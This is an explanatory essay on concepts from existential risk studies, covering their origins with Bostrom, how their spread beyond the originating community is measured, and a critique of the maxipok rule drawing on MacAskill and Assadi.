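# Existential-risk concepts that spread little beyond their originating community

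## The field that coined these concepts

Existential risk studies is a small academic field concerned with threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It took shape in the early 2000s around the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined its central term in 2002 and then, alone or with colleagues, coined much of the rest of its vocabulary. Four of those terms are usually said to have spread little beyond philosophers, effective altruists and writers on AI risk. They are maxipok (a rule of thumb that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first), astronomical waste (the good lives that never exist because humanity settles the universe late), the singleton (a world with one decision-maker at the top) and technological maturity (having nearly all the technological power that is feasible). Two others are said to have spread more widely. They are the information hazard (a risk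 of harm from spreading true information) and the unilateralist's curse (the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone).

Either half of that account could be wrong. Checking it starts with where the concepts came from and what their authors wanted them for.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a paper of March 2002, classified risks by scope and intensity. A risk is personal, local or global in scope, depending on whether it affects one person, a local group or all of humanity, including its descendants. It is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as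 risks whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The clause about potential extends the definition beyond extinction. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be horrible but, for Bostrom, endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A stable world government that permanently stopped technological progress would be an existential disaster even if nobody died of it. So would technological arrest, where the technology needed to transform the human condition proves too hard to develop. He sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names that play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much greater capacities and longer lives than ours.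 In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arrives and then slowly loses whatever made it valuable. Someone who thinks nothing is lost if people stay roughly as they are will accept bangs as existential disasters but question several of the crunches.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković used it as the title of a book they edited in 2008, and defined it as a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, traces how the threshold has changed. In the 2008 book, ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses counted as a global catastrophe. A 2016 report for the Global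 Challenges Foundation raised the threshold to a tenth of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to a quarter in 2022. The 1918 influenza killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, ten times the 2008 threshold, but that was about 5.4 per cent of the world's population at the time, so it doesn't meet the later definitions.

Humanity can recover from a global catastrophe, while an existential one closes off its future for good. Sundaram and Mani follow the common practice of treating existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic ones. That fits nuclear war or an engineered plague, but it doesn't quite fit technological arrest, which need not damage anyone's well-being. This mismatch may explain why their review defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or irreversible worldwide social collapse, leaving out unrealised potential. By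 contrast, in 2015 the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which makes the future even more central than it was in Bostrom's definition.

### The people and the institutes

Bostrom was at Yale when the 2002 paper appeared. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He published the paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits on intelligence, health and lifespan. Its adherents had found one another over the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s. The paper's acknowledgements give a fair picture of its first audience. They include the economist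 Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas, the moral philosopher Peter Singer and the philosopher John Leslie, who had published a book on human extinction in 1996.

Scientists had worried about the end of the world for decades before Bostrom. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, covers the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 on the hydrogen bomb, the Doomsday Clock, and the 1980s research on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks out the sun. These scientists mostly took one danger at a time, often one their own discipline had helped to create. Bostrom put all the dangers into one category and measured them by the future they would destroy. This created a need for general terms like "maxipok", which arguments against a particular bomb didn't require.

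In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. It was planned to run for three years. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, the institute began with three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first large project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. In November 2006 the institute helped to start the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which later gave rise to LessWrong, the forum where much of the community's discussion still happens. A conference in 2008 brought together people working on different catastrophes. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk, whose chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*,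 his 2014 bestseller.

Sandberg says the institute aimed to find neglected topics, invent the conceptual tools for working on them, and hand them on to others once they matured. Staff courted policymakers, entrepreneurs and researchers in particular fields as well as fellow academics. So if some of the vocabulary didn't spread, a lack of effort to share ideas wasn't the reason, though Sandberg is describing a general policy, not a campaign for any one term. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, which Sandberg attributed to bureaucratic hurdles, The Decoder reported in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

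Cambridge had meanwhile gained its own Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2011 according to Sundaram and Mani, who work there, or in 2012 according to Beard and Torres. The other large part of the community is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It grew up around Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 for people who pledge a share of their income to effective charities. The movement first focused on global poverty, but it overlapped considerably with Bostrom's circle from early on, since Ord also worked at the Oxford institute.

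### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves and note that many scholars have moved between them. They treat the concerned scientists as prehistory and begin the first wave with Bostrom, whereas Sundaram and Mani's retelling makes the scientists the first wave and puts Bostrom in the second. Participants in the field wrote both histories, and Torres has become a prominent critic of the ideas behind the first two waves, so the histories' judgements of motive need more caution than their chronology.

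The first wave, as they describe it, rested on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians hold that the better world is the one with more total well-being, so adding good lives makes the world better. A total utilitarian would prefer a world of three billion people, each with a well-being of 5 on some scale, to a world of one billion people at 10, because the totals are 15 billion and 10 billion. Yet everyone in the larger world is worse off than anyone in the smaller one. Many philosophers disagree with total utilitarianism. Jan Narveson's well-known reply was that utilitarians should want to make people happy and be neutral about making happy people. If he is right, it is no loss to anybody that future people would never be born, and extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to the people alive at the time.

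Scholars disagree about how much of the vocabulary depends on total utilitarianism. Beard and Torres treat total utilitarianism as part of the foundation. Bostrom claims wider support in the abstract of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he says that many theories of value make even small reductions in existential risk enormously valuable. Beard and Torres grant that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction. They add that most of these theories give this wrong less weight than utilitarians do, and the weight is what matters when someone has to choose between preventing extinction and doing something else.

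Effective altruists brought the second wave and a more explicit way of choosing between actions, which was to compare their expected values. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a coastguard with one boat can either rescue 20 people from a nearby wreck with certainty or try to reach a ship with 300 aboard with a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected numbers saved are 20 and 30. The rule therefore favours the second ship, even though the crew will probably save nobody. Most people can accept this, but the rule becomes much harder to accept when the probabilities are minute and the stakes unlimited. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to create an immense amount of happiness in return. You are almost sure that he is lying, but if he promises enough, the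 expected value of his promise exceeds that of the wallet.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; strong longtermists make it the main consideration in the most important decisions. The argument rests mainly on the claims that future people matter and that there may be very many of them. The astronomer Carl Sagan once calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Suppose a charity can either save ten thousand people today or lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. A millionth of 500 trillion is 500 million, so the second option has fifty thousand times the expected value of the first. Critics see the conclusion that ten thousand people should be left to die for a one-in-a-million change in the odds as a reason to distrust the method. The calculation also depends on the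 one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

The second wave brought money, recruits and new research centres. Beard and Torres estimate that by around 2020 a large share of the field's scholars, possibly a big majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy make up most of the third wave. They study how a disaster would unfold more than how valuable the future could be. Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre, for instance, asked of each scenario which critical system would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why nobody had prevented it. In an asteroid strike, the food supply would fail, a dust cloud would spread the damage, and nobody would have prevented the strike because there was no means of deflecting the asteroid. The lawyer and philosopher Karin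 Kuhlemann complained that the field had favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and messy ones such as soil erosion and overpopulation. She also thought extinction would be bad because of the suffering of the people going through it, not because of lives that would never begin.

Third-wave scholars define their terms more loosely, and many are content to write about "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse" without Bostrom's framework. Someone modelling harvests under a dust cloud, for example, doesn't need a measure of humanity's cosmic potential. So the first people who had little use for part of the vocabulary were already working in the field.

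### The six concepts and their dates

Maxipok and the singleton both come from the 2002 paper, maxipok from the closing section on policy and the singleton from the appendix. The source most often cited for the singleton is Bostrom (2006), *What is a Singleton?*, but a footnote there describes the note as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. He doesn't say where he published them. The obvious candidate is the appendix, which has the term, a short definition and two examples.

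Bostrom made technological maturity the benchmark for existential risk in 2013. Beard and Torres describe the 2002 definition as already built around it, but the 2002 paper doesn't use the term and relies on posthumanity instead. Technological maturity is less provocative than posthumanity, since one can discuss productive capacity without saying anything about enhanced human beings.

The remaining concepts also have precursors in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He worried there that Australian researchers had accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed half of even the vaccinated mice, and that their work had quickly appeared in the open literature. He later called this kind of risk an information hazard. He also argued that a state might have to act alone, and by force, to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The unilateralist's curse, which he described in 2016 with Thomas Douglas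 and Anders Sandberg, is a reason to be wary of such decisions.

| Concept | Year | First publication | Meaning | Question it was meant to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | 2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe | What should someone acting for humanity as a whole aim at first? |
| Singleton | 2002; separate note in 2006 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (appendix); then *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* | A world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level | What could solve coordination problems that rival powers cannot? |
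| Astronomical waste | 2003 | *Utilitas* | The good lives that never exist because humanity settles the universe later than it could have | What does delay cost, and should humanity therefore hurry or be careful? |
| Technological maturity | 2013 | *Global Policy* | Capabilities close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature | What would humanity have to reach for its potential not to count as lost? |
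| Information hazard | 2011; draft in 2009 | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* | A risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it | In what ways can knowledge do damage? |
| Unilateralist's curse | 2016 | *Social Epistemology* | When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the act happens more often than is best | When should someone who could act alone hold back? |

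## How to tell whether a concept has spread

Uptake is the adoption of a concept outside the community that originated it. For these six concepts, that community consists of existential-risk researchers, effective altruists, and the forums and institutes they share. Uptake has four grades: outsiders can cite a concept, use it in an argument, adapt it to their own purposes, or write it into a rule or procedure.

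Of the ways to take up a concept, citing a paper about it takes the least commitment. RePEc, an open database of economics research, lists works that cite Bostrom's 2013 paper on preventing existential risk. One of them, a 2017 study by Tung Manh Ho and colleagues, examines co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists. Human extinction has no obvious bearing on co-authorship, so the citation probably supports a passing remark.

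Outsiders use a concept when their conclusion depends on it. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 article in which James Scouras reviewed the likely effects of a nuclear war, including loss of infrastructure and changes to the climate. He concluded that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk, acknowledged large uncertainties, and called for urgent research.

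People adapt a concept when they change it to suit another field. In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues coined "global catastrophic biological risk" to direct researchers' attention to the largest biological threats, and several other biosecurity writers welcomed the term that year. Christian Huggel and colleagues made a bigger change in a 2022 paper on climate change, defining an existential risk as one that threatens the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community, a nation or humanity. The loss of one island community would qualify, whereas under Bostrom's scheme it would be a local disaster, however severe.

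A rule or procedure commits an institution to acting on the concept. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Sundaram and Mani take as a sign of the field's growing importance, requires national disaster planners to assess such risks. But a risk can qualify under the Act if its consequences are "severe enough to result in systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", with no minimum number of deaths, whereas Kemp and colleagues require the loss of a quarter of humanity. A concept can therefore reach the highest grade of uptake in a much weaker form than its authors intended, so it is worth recording both the grade and how much of the original meaning survives.

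### Words without concepts, and concepts without words

The easiest way to measure uptake is to search for the word, but a word can spread without its concept. "Existential risk" is an ordinary phrase for any threat to something's existence, and Sundaram and Mani warn that searches for it return articles about risks to a particular industry. Some of the six concepts have the same problem. A search for "singleton" also finds sets with one member in mathematics and a common design pattern in software, and engineers use "technological maturity" to mean that a component is ready to use. "Maxipok" has no other meaning, so a search for it gives much cleaner results.

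A concept can also spread without its word. The sociologist Robert Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, called one form of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes such a standard part of a field's knowledge that people stop naming its source. Merton thought that citations both lead readers to the source and give its author recognition, which he considered the basic reward in science. Once an idea is in every textbook, few readers need a citation to find it. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, writes that many of Merton's own contributions passed into the everyday practice of sociology without continuing attribution.

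Obliteration is a tempting explanation for anyone whose work goes uncited, so it needs testing. Merton believed that it had hidden his early contribution to the focus group, the method of interviewing several people together. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, checked the citations and found that they didn't follow the pattern obliteration predicts, but looked more like those of a "sleeping" source that later writers had rediscovered. A low citation count is therefore not evidence of obliteration unless the idea is also visibly in use.

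A concept that appears in another field may have arisen there independently. The Stern Review of 2006, a British study of the economics of climate change, treated the possibility of human extinction as one morally acceptable reason for giving future benefits less weight. Research on nuclear war is decades older than existential risk studies. Jehn and colleagues count both literatures as relevant to their field, but neither is evidence that Bostrom's ideas reached economists or nuclear scientists. Such evidence could be a citation, a shared author, or an unusual distinction that people are unlikely to have invented twice.

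### The spread of "existential risk"

"Existential risk" is a good benchmark for the six concepts. It comes from the same 2002 paper as maxipok and the singleton, so it has had as long to spread as they have, and researchers have measured how widely it spread.

Jehn and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They sorted the 3,437 documents they found using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less the more documents cite it. A book cited by a hundred documents in the set adds a hundredth to the link between any two of them, while a source cited by only two adds a half. Without this adjustment, papers could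 look similar simply because they all cited Bostrom's definition.

Software then grouped the linked documents into clusters. Roughly half of the 3,437 dropped out, mostly because they shared few references with the main group. The researchers read the titles and abstracts in each remaining cluster and rejected eight clusters by majority vote, including those in which "existential risk" meant the danger an illness poses to a patient. They later dropped three small clusters with very few relevant documents. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One contains the field's foundational texts, and the others deal with AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology.

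Fewer than a third of the documents containing the words made it into the review. This roughly indicates how much further the words have spread than the concepts, but it probably exaggerates the gap, because the method also excluded some relevant work. A manual check of the unconnected documents found several introductory books on existential risk and a well-known assessment of AI risk by Joseph Carlsmith. In some cases OpenAlex had an incorrect reference list or none.

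The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though these totals still include some false positives. Some of that growth comes from the originating community writing more. The most prolific authors mostly work at a few organisations devoted to the subject, including the Cambridge centre and, until it closed, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In the foundational and food-security clusters, a small group wrote most of the documents. About 60 per cent of publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom.

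Jehn and colleagues found that many fields take up existential or global catastrophic risk only as a discussion point. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" as a general description of how dangerous pandemics are. In the climate cluster, only two documents ask what an existential risk from climate change would be. One is Huggel's. In the other, Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan only set temperature thresholds, calling warming of more than 3°C catastrophic and more than 5°C beyond catastrophic. Food security is the exception. Its researchers started from the foundational texts and went on to study how to feed people after a volcanic winter or the loss of the electrical grid. But many of them work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation set up for this purpose, so their work is weak evidence of how outsiders treat the concept.

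Sundaram and Mani searched two commercial databases for publications up to 2024 and got much smaller numbers. Scopus had 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science had 244 and 76. The Scopus total is therefore at most 586, about a sixth of what the OpenAlex search returned, probably in large part because that search covered full texts. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis crude and point out that much of the field's output consists of reports, forum posts and informally circulated documents, which such databases miss. They found a similar geography, with the US and the UK accounting for 64.8 per cent of the literature in Scopus and Africa for 1.1 per cent. Sundaram also worked on the OpenAlex study, so the two studies aren't independent views of the field, although their searches were separate.

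"Existential risk" is more than three times as common as "global catastrophic risk" in both commercial databases. Jehn and colleagues found that it is also used much more vaguely. Writers who use "global catastrophic risk" almost always mean roughly what Bostrom and Ćirković meant in 2008, whereas "existential risk" often just means something very bad. The vaguer term may have spread further partly because it already made sense to people who had never heard of Bostrom.

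That vagueness eventually put off people who agreed with him. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the wording in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Will Douglas Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 2023). He said they would have used "existential risk" if they had wanted a "Rorschach-test type of statement", because the term means many things to many people. They wrote "extinction" so that nobody would think they meant damage to the economy, although many of them also worried about other risks.

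Heaven's article illustrates the problem. He describes a taxonomy by the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch as one of existential risks, but its first example is a popular chatbot that advises millions of people to drop out of college. Columbia Journalism Review, reporting on the statement, changed "risk of extinction" back to a "potentially existential threat". The plainer word didn't prevent misunderstanding either. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was about as serious as pandemics and nuclear war, and worth attention without panic.

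"Extinction" has nevertheless become the popular word. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described the panic that followed as being about human extinction and "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The public has therefore taken up the half of Bostrom's definition that concerns survival. The other half, which concerns humanity's lost potential and underlies maxipok and astronomical waste, has spread much less.

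### Citation counts for the six source texts

Citation counts are the usual way to compare the reach of individual papers, but dated counts could be found for only two of the source texts. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, lists 104 downloads and no citation count for *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

| Concept | Source text | Citations | Where and when counted | Citing fields |
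|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok; singleton | Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks | No dated count found | – | – |
| Singleton | Bostrom's 2006 note | No dated count found | – | – |
| Astronomical waste | Bostrom's 2003 article | 102 | Cambridge University Press, July 2024 | Not given |
| Astronomical waste | The same article | 10 | RePEc (EconPapers site), March 2025 | Not given |
| Technological maturity | Bostrom's 2013 paper | 42, or about 38 without duplicates | RePEc (IDEAS site), December 2025 | Policy, risk analysis, climate and environment, economics, management, tourism |
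| Information hazard | Bostrom's 2011 paper | No dated count found | – | – |
| Unilateralist's curse | Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's 2016 article | No dated count found | – | – |

The two citation counts for *Astronomical Waste* (2003) differ by a factor of ten, although they were taken less than a year apart. RePEc specialises in economics, and Bostrom published the article in *Utilitas*, a philosophy journal, so RePEc probably misses most of the people who cite it. Comparing the publisher's 102 with RePEc's 42 for the 2013 paper would therefore be meaningless. For scale, Merton quotes figures from the citation researcher Eugene Garfield in which only 0.3 per cent of papers had more than a hundred citations over twenty years. People publish and cite far more now than they did when those figures were compiled decades ago, but the article is not obscure.

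Papers of different ages are harder to compare. Within RePEc, *Astronomical Waste* has gained about one citation every two years, against about three a year for the 2013 paper, a gap of roughly seven to one. Dividing by years in print is the standard correction, but here it puts the older article at an unfair disadvantage, because hardly anyone worked in the field during its first decade. If the literature grew at a steady rate from 10 documents in 2010 to 150 in 2023, it doubled about every three and a third years, and about nine-tenths of it appeared after the 2013 paper. The older article's ten-year start therefore gave it very little advantage. For citations from inside the field, total citations are the fairer comparison, and the 2013 paper leads by about four to one. For citations from outside, dividing by years makes more sense, because that literature was already large in 2003.

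Counting the citations that each paper received in the same recent period would be better still, because every paper would then have had the same potential readers. RePEc's list allows this for the 2013 paper, which 22 works cited between 2020 and 2024. The copy of the list dates from December 2025 but includes nothing from that year, so the database is evidently slow to add new citations.

The list also shows that a citation total reveals little about spread. Nine of the 38 or so works appeared in *Global Policy*, the journal that had published the paper. Bostrom, Sandberg or Seth Baum, one of the field's most prolific authors, wrote or co-wrote six. The rest include work by outsiders, such as climate scientists, management researchers and two writers on space tourism. The total also includes critics. Mollie Gleiberman cites the paper in a study of what she calls effective altruism's "strategic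 ambiguity", which is a kind of uptake but hardly an endorsement.

A citation count also can't separate the concepts within a paper. Someone who cites the 2002 paper only for its definition of existential risk still adds to the apparent reach of maxipok and the singleton. None of the titles on RePEc's list for the 2013 paper contains "technological maturity". The 2002 paper's count can also miss uses of its concepts. *Superintelligence*, which Jehn and colleagues say has more citations than any of the field's founding texts, also discusses the singleton, and a reader who met the idea there will naturally cite the book.

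Much of the use that matters most leaves no citation. An official who drafts a rule on dangerous research doesn't need to cite a philosophy journal, and databases don't index the forums where the originating community does much of its thinking. In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected AI alignment research from many kinds of source and found only a small fraction of it in conventional academic outlets. A concept that people discuss constantly on LessWrong, or that a laboratory has built into its publication policy, could have as few citations as one that nobody uses.

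## Maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome

Maxipok is a rule for setting priorities. Bostrom introduced it in 2002 as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The name combines "maximise", "p" for probability and "OK".

Bostrom argued first that existential disaster is fairly likely. He thought it misguided to put the probability below 25 per cent, though he added that even 1 per cent would deserve serious attention. His second premise was that such a disaster would be enormously bad because humanity would lose its whole future. Anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should therefore treat reducing existential risk as "a dominant consideration". He also worried that people drift towards spending their time and money on projects that feel good, and reducing existential risk gives little of that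 feeling because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims to help.

In 2013 Bostrom moved the rule from the end of the paper to the first section and described it as a rule for "impersonal moral action". It is meant for someone with a million pounds to give away and no special tie to any recipient, not for a parent choosing her daughter's school. Even for the donor, he called maxipok a rule of thumb, to be followed unless there is a good reason not to, because preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral end. He also accepted that reducing existential risk could occasionally be wrong, for instance when one existential catastrophe would prevent a worse one.

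Near the end of the same paper, Bostrom makes the stronger claim that, given certain assumptions, the problem of making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok. In the abstract, he calls maxipok a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns". A donor could accept the rule of thumb but reject the stronger claim. Much of the later argument about maxipok depends on which version people have in mind.

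### Why Bostrom rejected maximin

Both papers contrast maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is best. A saver who follows maximin puts her money in a bank deposit rather than shares, because she could lose more in shares.

Bostrom thought maximin useless for existential risk because nobody can eliminate the risk completely. His example is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst outcome of every act therefore includes imminent extinction, and the acts differ only in how pleasant the remaining time would be. He wrote that maximin implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids this problem because a disaster that nobody can influence lowers the chance of an OK outcome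 by the same proportion whatever people do, so it doesn't change which act is best.

Bostrom's objection defeats only the strictest version of maximin. An engineer who designs a dam for the worst flood ignores vacuum decay because she leaves out anything she considers too improbable. She avoids Bostrom's conclusion, but her cut-off requires her to judge probabilities, and people use maximin mostly when they can't estimate them. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous method gives precise probabilities for the more speculative existential risks. Someone following maxipok has to estimate how much an act would change those probabilities, which is harder still.

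Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that aims for a good enough outcome. Any outcome that avoids catastrophe counts as OK, and a wonderful future counts no more than a mediocre one.

### A world government that makes the world safer and worse

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, criticises this indifference. Will MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, and both authors argue from within strong longtermism. They think there are ways to improve the far future besides reducing existential risk.

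They imagine a time when small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the chance that terrorists cause human extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time.

To compare the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi measure each act against a baseline, b, in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. For any act x, Px is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if someone does x. Kx is the expected value of the future if someone does x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of x is PxKx, and its advantage over the baseline is PxKx − PbKb. Subtracting and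 adding PxKb splits this into two parts:

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the act's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In the example, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. If Kb is set at 1, Kx is 0.95. The world government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so overall it makes the future worse by 0.04. Under maxipok, the government is still preferable because it makes an OK outcome certain. On these numbers, it would be worth having only if the extinction risk without it were above 5 per cent.

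The result depends on where "drastic" begins, because only a drastic and permanent loss of potential counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the line is at half of the future's value. A government that reduced that value by 49 per cent would still be an OK outcome, and maxipok would imply accepting it to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction. At 51 per cent, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would imply rejecting it.

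Bostrom's 2013 paper partly supports the critics. He points out that small inefficiencies add up to a very large loss if they persist over an astronomically long future, and that a temporary dip in welfare might be worth accepting for a slightly more efficient long run. A permanent 1 per cent loss is an example, but maxipok leaves it out because it is far too small to be a catastrophe.

The formula also gives every catastrophe the same value, so it leaves out any benefit from making a catastrophe less terrible. This omission matters if some futures are much worse than extinction.

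### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be a good guide if futures like the 5-per-cent-worse one hardly ever occurred. Bostrom made roughly this point in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which MacAskill and Assadi quote. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, than if they vary continuously.

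MacAskill and Assadi call the strong version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all the probability is in two clusters of futures, one worth almost nothing and the other highly valuable, and that no action can move the future in between. If differences within each cluster are also small, the only thing worth doing is to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one. They examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

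One argument for maxipok is that good societies converge, so any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply with an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. A subtler argument is that people soon have enough for themselves, so very rich people might spend nearly everything else on doing good, even if they care about it only a little. But they might care more about outranking one another, or spend the surplus on temples to a favoured god, so great wealth wouldn't necessarily serve good goals.

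Another argument for maxipok is that goodness has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoilt Earth sounds nearly as good as things could get, and hardly anyone would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. If value levels off there, most surviving civilisations will end up near the ceiling. However, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to reach it and high enough that humanity hasn't nearly reached it already. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a floor, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and it might then be best to promote extinction, the opposite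 of what maxipok recommends.

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the rest, a thousand times or more, that a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. This argument requires neither convergence nor a ceiling. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints that the range is very wide. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure behaves similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they reject the inference that because almost all *possible* uses of matter are worthless, almost all *likely* ones are too. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still produces cars.

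Even if the third argument succeeds, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If only one group uses its share in the best way, the future's value will depend on the size of that share, which could be anything from none of the universe to all of it. This is the best argument against Dichotomy, because it works on many theories of what is valuable. It is weaker if there are very many independent groups, because the good and bad ones might average out to much the same total in every future where humanity survives. People could then influence little except whether humanity survives. Early decisions that affected all the groups at once could still change the average, but nobody knows whether such decisions exist.

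MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy and an even spread of values equally likely should still expect a good chance of a future of middling value. A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the best futures might be far better if Dichotomy is true, and so dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to wilder theories on which the best futures are better still, much as Pascal's mugger wins by promising more.

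Maxipok could also hold without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually faded, as those of most ancient Egyptian politics have. MacAskill and Assadi answer that lasting change is at least as likely this century as extinction. They expect it to come from artificial general intelligence, AI able to do practically any intellectual work, which could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. They also think star systems may be easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division of space would last. Both mechanisms are plausible, but MacAskill and Assadi offer no calculation to support their judgement that lasting change is at least as likely as extinction. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. This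 rule would give less weight to preventing an AI takeover than Maxipok does, because AIs that replaced humanity could carry on that civilisation.

### Can a rule of thumb be false?

Some effective altruists have objected that MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a position Bostrom never proposed. They argue that maxipok is a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules the same people could follow.

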